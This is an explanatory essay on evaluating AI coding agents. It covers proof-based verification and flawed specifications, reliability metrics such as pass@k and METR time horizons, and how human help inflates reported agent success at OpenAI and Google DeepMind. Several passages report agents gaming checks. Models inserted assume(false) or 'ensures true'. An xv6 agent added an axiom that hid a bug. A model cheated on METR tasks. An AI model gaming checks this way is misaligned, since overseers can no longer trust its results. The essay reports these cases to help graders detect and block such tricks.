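De Moura argues that trying to prove a program correct exposes wrong assumptions, because the proof fails. This is true if the specification requires too much, but one that requires too little only makes the proof easier.

In the CLEVER audit, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for the human-written specifications and proved 104 of them correct, but 34 of those proofs were for flawed specifications. The attempts at proof revealed only about half of the flawed specifications. Comparing each specification with a second one, written independently from the same description, revealed far more.

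A program can also pass verification without any check that its answers are right. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system that generates code through Dafny. On HumanEval's short problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination but not whether the answers were right. The model had followed the example in its prompt, which also lacked a postcondition.

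Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a postcondition tied to a separate specification, but 11% to 15% of its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests. Most of these failures presumably come from specifications that didn't capture the task, although a faulty test or translation could also cause one.

Existing code can mislead an agent writing a specification, just as it can mislead one writing tests. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for faulty programs. The models produced a valid specification that matched the plain-language requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. In a smaller number of cases, the verifier accepted the faulty program.

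De Moura also writes that a proof "cannot be gamed", but this holds only if the agent can't change what is being proved or add assumptions. Bursuc and colleagues had to block programs that contained `assume(false)`, since any conclusion follows from a falsehood, and stop models from replacing a postcondition with `ensures true`. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unsolved in Vero, the grader rejected 14% because the model had tried to cheat. One agent working on xv6 changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, which hid a bug that the agent had not noticed.

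These tricks are fairly easy to stop. A grader can keep the specification in a file that the agent can't edit and list every axiom that the final theorem uses. A theorem that looks legitimate but proves nothing useful is harder to notice. Near the end of the xv6 project, the theorem about surviving a crash assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it didn't show that any saved file would survive. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

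People can also test a specification before anyone attempts a proof. Each VERINA problem comes with wrong outputs that a good specification must reject. For the sorting function, one such output could be a list of zeros. Agents can help too, as they found the errors in CLEVER that its authors had missed, whereas an earlier automatic check had flagged only 18 problems. A person still has to decide which reading of the request is intended.

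### What a proof takes for granted

A verified program runs on an operating system and a processor, and may communicate over a network. The proof contains assumptions about all of them, which Sion and April denote by W.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers. The bugs were in the specifications, in the verification tools, and in the thin layer of unverified code that connected each system to its surroundings. The study is also good evidence for verification, because Fonseca and colleagues report finding no bugs in the verified protocols themselves in more than eight months of searching (quoted in a mailing-list post by Faria, 2017).

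The Lean version of zlib had similar results in April 2026. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend of fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to try to crash it. A Claude agent ran the code 105 million times and found no memory faults in the Lean code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. The agent also crashed the code that opens zip archives, which no proof covered, by giving it a file whose contents were listed as several exabytes.

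The lack of memory faults is partly due to the Lean language, which prevents many of them in any program, verified or not. But as in Fonseca and colleagues' study, both of the faults found were outside what the theorems covered.

One reply is to extend the proof to more of what the program depends on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the finished machine code of xv6 instead of its source code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result. Their proof relies on a formal model of the RISC-V processor, which they compared with an emulator, a physical board and a simulated chip design. The official model itself contained a bug. They also found that xv6 worked only on processors that start in a particular mode. People had tested it on an emulator that starts in that mode, but the RISC-V standard specifies a different one.

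Even the most extensive proof relies on a model of something physical. Still, a bug in a widely used processor model affects everyone who relies on it, so far more people have a reason to look for it than for a fault in one company's billing code.

### Properties that are hard to state

Some properties can be formalised but are easy to leave out. The xv6 theorem restricts what the system may print without requiring it to print anything, so a kernel that froze at once would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich checked for this by running xv6 and seeing output. They have not yet proved that one process can't leak information to another.

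Specifications also often omit speed. In Vero, agents sometimes replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to verify. In the five cases that Ye and colleagues found, this let the agents prove all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original algorithms.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on agents that wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a language for high-reliability systems. The prover missed some faults: "The proof was correct, but the relevant property had never been specified." Only ordinary tests, connections to other systems and human review caught these faults.

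De Moura has a good answer for some of these cases, which is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and have the AI prove that a fast program always gives the same results. This works well for sorting or compression. It helps little with making a web page easy to use, or with the maintainers' requirement that code be pleasant to change later, because nobody has a simple program that computes either quality.

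### Will cheap proofs make verified software ordinary?

De Moura expects machine-checked proofs to establish that software is correct. Verification has been rare because experts had to write the proofs by hand, which could take years. If AI can write them cheaply, he argues, people can rebuild the most widely used software with proofs, starting with cryptography, basic libraries, databases and compilers. Everyone else could then build on the verified parts. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) likewise argues that agents have made formal methods practical.

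The strongest support for this comes from maintenance. Any change to xv6's source code alters the machine code, which changes thousands of details in the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human engineers would want to repair the proof after every change, but agents did so within several hours each time.

The effort of writing and reading specifications has not fallen to the same degree. To know exactly what the main xv6 theorem guarantees, a reader has to understand about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus 21,000 for the official processor model. The kernel has fewer than 7,000 lines. Much of the specification is reusable, since the next verified kernel could use the same processor model, and only about 1,600 of the lines describe what the user may type and what the console may show.

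De Moura's forecast is therefore most plausible for the software he lists first, such as compression formats and encryption methods. These have stable written standards and millions of users, so a careful specification is well worth the effort of writing it. A company's discount rules, by contrast, may change every month and be known only to a few employees. Even if an agent could prove that kind of software correct without human effort, most of the work would remain, because people would still have to write the specification and keep it up to date.

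## Does an agent succeed every time?

A proof or a good set of tests can show that one program is correct, but not that the agent that wrote it would succeed again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs with the same instructions can end differently. Even with that randomness switched off, rounding differences and server load can change the outcome, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

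### Counting repeated attempts

Researchers describe repeated attempts with two numbers. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability p each time, independently of its other attempts, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p at 90% and eight attempts, pass@8 is 99.999999% and pass^8 is 43%.

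pass@8 is the relevant number for someone who can recognise a correct result. A team with a good test oracle can run an agent eight times and keep whichever program passes. Without an oracle, the extra attempts only give the team more programs to choose from. Someone who gives an agent eight similar jobs and uses the results unchecked should care about pass^8.

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so it doesn't show how the failures are spread. Here are three agents that all score 50%:

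| Agent | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has a 50% chance on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Always solves half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always solves a third, never solves a third, has a 50% chance on the rest | 50% | 67% | 33% |

The bottom row resembles the results of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

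METR usually runs an agent six to eight times per task. GPT-5 got the same result every time on two thirds of the tasks. With a 50% chance of success in each of six runs, it would have done so on only about 3% of them. So most of its failures were not due to chance, and running it again would not have helped.

Mixed results were more common for a later model on longer tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. The model could therefore be described as able to do 74% or 21% of these tasks, depending on whether it has to solve them reliably.

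A handful of successful runs is weak evidence that an agent succeeds every time. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding in all of six runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the hidden tests in all 15 of Sion and April's runs, but an agent with a success rate of 82% would do that in about one in 20 such experiments. Showing with the usual 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure.

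### How consistent are current agents?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each task they used from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks whose answers earlier work had verified. Neither is a coding benchmark, so the results are only indirect evidence about coding agents.

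Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. All the models tested had low consistency, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

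The researchers also combined consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose much more slowly than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Even so, pass^k may have improved substantially. Suppose an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90%. Its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0 and then returns to 0.64, while pass^5 rises from almost zero to 3% and then 59%. The consistency measure is designed to be separate from ability, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. The overall score also falls if an agent takes its steps in a different order or spends a different amount of money each time, which may not matter to someone who only wants a working program.

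The predictability results show more directly whether agents know when they are wrong. After each run, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. Recent models are better calibrated, so their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence after each one is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which tasks it failed. Identifying the failures requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence after successes than after failures. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

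Rewording the instructions also changed the results for many models, so two users who want the same thing may get different results if they phrase the request differently. But most models coped well with technical faults such as a tool that stopped responding.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Longer tasks are usually harder for agents. METR usually quotes its time horizons for a 50% success rate, but can calculate them for other rates. The horizons are based on how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

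For most tasks, METR pays experienced professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, which is close to 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. In METR's model, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

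t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

METR originally gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/b), which makes b about 0.8. The formula then gives these horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon for GPT-5 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
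| 50% | 137 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR |
| 90% | 9 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 99% | Half a minute | Extrapolation |
| 99.9% | 2 seconds | Extrapolation |

A much better agent would still have a short 99% horizon if its slope were the same as GPT-5's. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. With GPT-5's slope, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about three minutes.

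### Why METR gives no 99% figure

That three-minute figure is not a sound basis for planning, and METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, and the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result. If one task in 100 has a faulty grader that rejects correct work, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

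The curve also fits easy tasks poorly, and a 99% horizon depends on those tasks. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. To show how much this matters, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could fall more steeply.

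Those failures are a nuisance when estimating the 50% horizon, but they are the most important results for anyone who needs an agent to succeed every time. METR also tried a curve that never rises above 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail at trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts. If that curve is right, agents would not reach a 99.9% success rate even on the shortest tasks.

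Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly changed over this range. An agent with a 99% horizon of three minutes might therefore be almost as good as one with a 99% horizon of 20 minutes.

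Even the 50% horizons are uncertain. METR's January 2026 version of the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of them had measured human times, according to *Time Horizon 1.1*. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, although the model was the same. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The growth rate is easier to estimate, because an error that affects every model in the same way cancels out. METR found that 50% horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%.

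### The November 2026 update

By the autumn of 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models reliably. Cheating made the estimates even less certain, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a new version of the test in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially on work that software can grade. Models did worse when success was a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

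Models are improving at some of this work, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A model could presumably clear that bar without producing something METR would use.

One likely reason for the gap is that companies train models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest when a program can check the answer. The oracle problem therefore affects how agents learn as well as how people test them. When the result of a decision takes months to appear, as with choosing a research direction, companies have little feedback for training.

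METR's evaluations of individual models show the same weakness. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, to be substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, based mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic.

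Ordinary work seems to be harder for agents than benchmark tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used a general index of AI ability to estimate that METR's 80% horizon would have been 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. This is 133 times the 80% horizon he calculates from OpenAI's figures on its own staff's tasks, so that second horizon must be about 12 minutes.

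The size of this ratio is uncertain because it compares an extrapolated benchmark result with real work. Some real requests are also impossible for any agent, as Naam discusses. But even if Naam's comparison were off by a factor of ten, a large gap would remain.

### Do small errors multiply?

A common argument against long unsupervised jobs is that errors accumulate over an agent's steps, as Dijkstra calculated for the components of a program. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right will get all 20 steps of a job right with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Agents can make hundreds of tool calls before they reply, so by this argument their chances on a long job would be poor.

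METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) gave some support to this argument. Agents often had the knowledge for each step but struggled to carry out many steps in a row.

The calculation assumes, however, that nobody ever corrects an error. Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, therefore includes the chance of catching one. If C is the chance that a step contains no error and P the chance of catching an error before it spreads, the chance that the step turns out well is C + (1 − C)P. With C at 99%, catching errors makes a large difference:

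| Share of errors caught and repaired | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Large projects would be practically impossible if agents couldn't fix their mistakes. Carlini's C compiler has about 100,000 lines. Even if agents got each line right 99.99% of the time, the chance of writing them all without a mistake would be about 0.005%. The agents did make mistakes, and the tests let them find and fix enough for the compiler to compile Linux.

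But checking can also do harm, which Gorman's formula leaves out. Suppose the agent catches 90% of its errors but also mistakes 1% of its correct steps for errors and breaks them. Correct steps are 99 times as common as wrong ones, so it breaks slightly more steps than it repairs. The chance of completing 20 steps drops to 80%, lower than with no checking. The SpecGuardBench results showed that false alarms are a real problem for coding agents.

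METR's data allow a rough test of the multiplication argument, and success on long tasks falls much more slowly than the argument predicts. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a 137-minute task would have a 25% chance of completing one twice as long and a 6% chance of completing one four times as long. The fitted curve for GPT-5 gives 36% and 24%.

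Repairing errors could explain this, but so could differences between tasks. If agents find some long tasks easy and some short ones impossible, length will matter less on average. GPT-5's results favour the second explanation, because on two thirds of the tasks of similar length it either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. If its failures came from random errors adding up, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results.

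### The cost of each further nine

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Gorman, who trains software developers, argues that people who see an agent succeed 90% of the time wrongly assume that fixing the remaining 10% will be quick. Going from 90% to 99% means eliminating nine out of every ten failures. In his experience with high-integrity software, this is as hard as reaching 90% was, and going from 99% to 99.9% is just as hard.

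The usual reply is that agents are becoming more reliable as well as more capable. According to METR, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so horizons at higher success rates should follow a similar trend.

These positions are closer than they sound. If the slope of METR's curve stays at 0.8, each doubling of the 50% horizon multiplies the odds of success on any given task by about 1.75. Going from 90% to 99% raises the odds from 9:1 to 99:1, which takes about four doublings, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about four more. Each additional nine therefore takes roughly the same amount of work, as Gorman argues, but if the horizon doubles every 131 days, a new one would arrive about every year and a half.

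That forecast depends on the trend continuing and on the slope staying the same at success rates nobody has measured. There are some signs that the slope won't stay the same. GPT-5's 50% horizon was between five and six times as long as its 80% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 the ratio was more than ten in METR's standard analysis. Most of that increase disappeared when METR removed the failures on easy tasks. If a small share of unpredictable failures remains as models improve, longer horizons won't bring the later nines. Rabanser and colleagues' finding that consistency has improved little supports this concern.

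Gorman also notes that 99.9% per step is far better than most development teams have achieved. People manage with less because colleagues, tests and users catch many of their mistakes. He suspects that agents are most economical with a person still closely involved, because checks good enough for longer unsupervised runs would cost more than the extra autonomy is worth. He gives no figures for that cost, and it must vary widely between projects. Carlini had ready-made test suites, but a company with a new product has to write its own.

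## How much of the success depends on human help?

Developers who stay closely involved, as Gorman suggests, answer the agent's questions, stop it when it heads in the wrong direction and clean up its code. Because the finished program reflects both their work and the agent's, we need a record of what the developers did to judge what the agent could have done alone.

### Where people can enter a run

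A success is autonomous if the agent finishes the task correctly with no human action between the instruction and the accepted result. People can influence the result at nine points, three of them before the agent starts:

| What a person does | Example | Does it happen in a typical benchmark? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses the task | Cognition picked Devin's Upwork job | Yes, beforehand |
| Writes the specification | Cognition shortened the client's request | Yes, beforehand |
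| Prepares the environment | Carlini collected test suites for the C compiler | Yes, beforehand |
| Gives a hint | A user asks "what about 1900?" | No |
| Approves or refuses an action | A user won't let the agent delete a file | No |
| Restarts the run | Kaashoek and Zeldovich discarded days of proofs and sent a more precise request | No, a new run counts as another attempt |
| Picks the best attempt | A team runs an agent eight times and keeps one program | Only if the score is pass@k, and then the grader picks |
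| Repairs the result | Cursor fixed its browser's code after complaints | No |
| Accepts the result | A maintainer merges a pull request | No, tests decide |

Some kinds of human help contribute more to an agent's success than they appear to. A person who restarts a failed run adds nothing to the code, but if the agent succeeds half the time, one restart raises the success rate to 75%. The person is acting as the test oracle by judging that the run failed. Refusing an action also helps, because the agent learns that its plan was wrong.

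An agent can succeed without supervision even when people did a large part of the work before the run. ProgramBench, a benchmark that Meta released in May 2026, gives an agent a program that it can run but not read, and asks it to write new code that behaves the same way. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the agent works in a sealed container with no internet access, and has 1,000 steps and six hours. Nobody can give it hints, but it can get the correct output for any input by running the original program. Four leading agents used 23% to 34% of their actions to do this. A good score therefore shows that an agent can work alone when somebody has given it an excellent way to check its output.

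Benchmarks usually report these conditions because others need them to repeat the test. Demonstrations can allow everything in the table, and they often describe human help vaguely, such as by saying that "one engineer" supervised the port of Bun.

A demonstration from Google DeepMind is more explicit about human help. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) describe how four agents received a single instruction, to defeat the dragon at the end of the game. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their players, died 605 times and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Researchers could watch the run and pause or stop it, but did not intervene. They also disclose that they set the game to Easy, used a randomly generated world that nobody had explored beforehand, and gave the agents an existing library for controlling players. This description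 is enough to fill in most of the table. Nobody had to judge the result either, because the game determines whether the dragon is dead, but the demonstration consists of only one run.

### One log, three success rates

Suppose a team gives an agent 20 tasks and keeps a log:

- The agent finished 8 tasks correctly without help.
- It finished 5 after one hint.
- It finished 4 after a person rewrote part of the code.
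- It failed 3.

The success rate is 40% if only unaided work counts, and 65% if tasks where a person gave a hint but wrote no code also count. It rises to 85% if every task that ended in working code counts, including those where a person wrote some of it. A company could truthfully advertise any of these rates, but the 40% is the relevant one for someone who plans to leave the agent running overnight, when nobody is there to help.

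Even that number is only an estimate of what the agent would do alone. People tend to step in at the first sign of trouble. The agent might have found its own mistake a few minutes later in some of the nine tasks where they did. The team may also have accepted a wrong result among the eight. With only 20 tasks, the true rate could be between about 19% and 64%.

The category "one hint" covers very different amounts of help. For the leap-year function, a hint could be "carry on", which reveals nothing about the solution, or "what about 1900?", which reveals the only difficult part of the task. If a log keeps the text of each hint, readers can judge how much each one helped.

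An agent can save a lot of time without being autonomous. Say each task would take a person three hours by hand, or 60 hours in total. With the agent, the team spends its time as follows:

| Work | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewing all 20 results, 15 minutes each | 5 hours |
| Giving 5 hints, 5 minutes each | 25 minutes |
| Rewriting part of 4 programs, 90 minutes each | 6 hours |
| Doing the 3 failed tasks by hand | 9 hours |
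| Total | 20 hours 25 minutes |

The team saves about two thirds of its time with an agent that finishes only 40% of its tasks alone. But the team spends a quarter of the remaining time on review, including two hours on the eight results the agent produced without help.

### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports how often coding agents succeeded at tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records of work, to determine whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but in the most recent six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had involved at least one human intervention.

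Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change a success rate considerably. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 30 fail and 30 are unclear, the published rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. The true rate could be anything from 40% to 70%.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) updated these results with a revised method. The new figures are the estimated share of tasks that agents completed with no human intervention, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports:

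| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones in seven months. Somebody at OpenAI wanted these tasks done, so they are better evidence about ordinary work than most benchmarks. The human completion times are less reliable than METR's, because OpenAI estimated them instead of timing people.

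An unaided completion rate can be much lower than the overall success rate. If researchers still intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, then the 35% that agents finished alone would be less than half of all successes, and the overall success rate would be above 70%. This is only an illustration, because the two reports used different methods.

OpenAI estimated that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The figure was 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

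The summary of Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* turns this into the claim that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". That doesn't follow, because the 75% includes tasks that agents completed with human help. In the invented log, the same mistake would mean reporting 12 failures instead of 3.

Code that serves models has to be fast as well as correct and has to fit into a large existing system, which probably explains part of the difference. The 79% may also be easier to achieve than it sounds. If nothing goes wrong in 79% of training runs, an agent that never raised an alarm would be right 79% of the time. As with code review, we would need separate counts of missed problems and false alarms to judge the agents.

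### How delegation changes the rates

The 46% is a share of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not of all research tasks of that length. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so the increase since March may not be due only to better agents.

The figures for monitoring and serving code show how this could happen. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and agents always succeeded at the rates OpenAI reported, increasing monitoring from 20% to 40% of the tasks would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September report did find that the use of agents to monitor runs increased notably between January and August.

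Overall success rates can also hide progress if people delegate harder tasks as agents improve. Suppose agents initially finish 70% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, and researchers give them equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 42.5%. Later, the agents finish 90% of easy tasks and 35% of hard ones, but researchers now trust them more and make 80% of the tasks hard. The overall rate rises by only 3.5 percentage points, to 46%, although the rate for each kind of task has risen by 20.

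There is some evidence that people are delegating harder work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI's researchers also delegated longer and higher-level tasks more often as the year went on. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of the effect of this shift, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI's agents may therefore have improved more than the table shows.

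Other changes would raise the numbers. Researchers learn which requests work and how to word them, and the resulting successes count as the agent's. The median researcher also used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, according to EconoTimes. Some researchers run four or more agents at once. If they give several agents the same problem and keep the best answer, the record for that answer may show no intervention even though a person chose it.

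OpenAI could separate these effects by giving the March and October models the same sample of tasks, with the same instructions and budget, so that any difference in results would come from the agents.

### Google DeepMind's 88%

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, and that people are still involved in the parts being automated. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

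The remaining 12% or so did not. The two companies counted different things, so comparing this figure with OpenAI's 46% doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are nearly four times as independent.

- Google DeepMind counted code changes, which can be a single line. OpenAI counted tasks of a given estimated length, including some that may have produced no code.
- OpenAI's percentage is based on work that researchers gave to agents. Google DeepMind's seems to cover code changes in general, including those where a person led the work.
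- A failed task lowers OpenAI's rate. An attempt that never became a code change may not appear in Google DeepMind's data at all.
- "Steer" could include an engineer's initial plan, which OpenAI would treat as part of the instruction.

Both percentages could describe the same company. Suppose it makes 100 code changes, each a separate task. Engineers lead 74 of them, perhaps with AI writing most of the lines. Agents take on the other 26, finishing 12 alone and 14 with human help. People then steer or contribute to 88% of the changes, while agents complete 46% of their own tasks unaided.

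The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker measure of autonomy. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI produced 75% of Google's new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers had to approve that code. An engineer who dictates every function to an agent and rejects half of the results could still end up with a program written entirely by AI.

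Naam puts the two companies on one scale. His ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes for Google, close to the 12 minutes for OpenAI. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, because the companies counted different things and the conversion can't correct for that.

### METR's trials with developers

Researchers can test whether people finish tasks sooner with AI than without it, rather than measuring how often an agent succeeds alone. The time with AI includes writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes, so researchers don't have to define what counts as an intervention.

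Becker, Rush and colleagues ran such a trial for METR in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The result is dated, because it concerns models that are nearly two years old, and it covers developers who knew their code unusually well. But the developers' mistaken impression is still relevant. If people can't tell whether AI has made them faster, they probably can't reliably remember how much they helped an agent either, so a log has to record help as it happens.

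According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) on its follow-up study, which covers December 2025 to February 2026, more recent models appear to speed developers up materially. But METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable, partly because developers had come to depend on AI. Some declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

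Suppose 100 tasks each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for 50 of them but makes no difference to the rest. On average, it saves 25%. If developers withhold 40 of the 50 tasks where AI helps, the study contains 10 tasks that take half an hour with AI and 50 that take an hour, so the measured saving is about 8%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because developers withhold the tasks before assignment. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggest.

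It is also hard to measure how much AI speeds up developers because many now run several agents at the same time. Suppose a developer needs 40 minutes for a task by hand. With agents, each task takes an hour from start to finish, but the developer works on three at once. Judged by time per task, AI makes the developer 50% slower, even though the developer now finishes three tasks an hour instead of one and a half.

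METR is redesigning these studies and has explored alternatives, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave. Such analysis resembles OpenAI's approach and has the same weakness, since people choose which tasks to give the agents.

### What an evaluation should report

OpenAI's figures include the tasks that agents didn't finish alone, unlike a count of merged pull requests. The company has also proposed that AI labs publish indicators of how much AI speeds up the development of later AI. Outsiders can't always see such evidence. According to Naam, METR recently examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models were accelerating AI progress, but Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

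To tell autonomous success from supervised success, a reader needs to know:

- who chose the tasks, what they chose them from, and which tasks they left out;
- the full instruction, and any tests, reference programs or other material that people prepared;
- how many times the agent tried each task, including abandoned runs, and who picked the result;
- every human action after the instruction, with the text of each hint, the actions people approved or refused, and any code they changed;
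- who or what accepted the result, and whether anyone found a fault later;
- separate counts of tasks finished unaided, finished after a hint, finished after a repair, failed and uncertain;
- how much time people spent, including time spent reviewing work that turned out to be fine.

For the invented log, the team could report most of this in one paragraph and attach the hints in a file. It might write that it drew 20 tasks at random from 60 open bug reports, ran the agent once on each, and got 8 unaided successes, 5 after a hint, 4 after a repair and 3 failures. It would add that people spent 11 hours and 25 minutes on review, hints and repairs.

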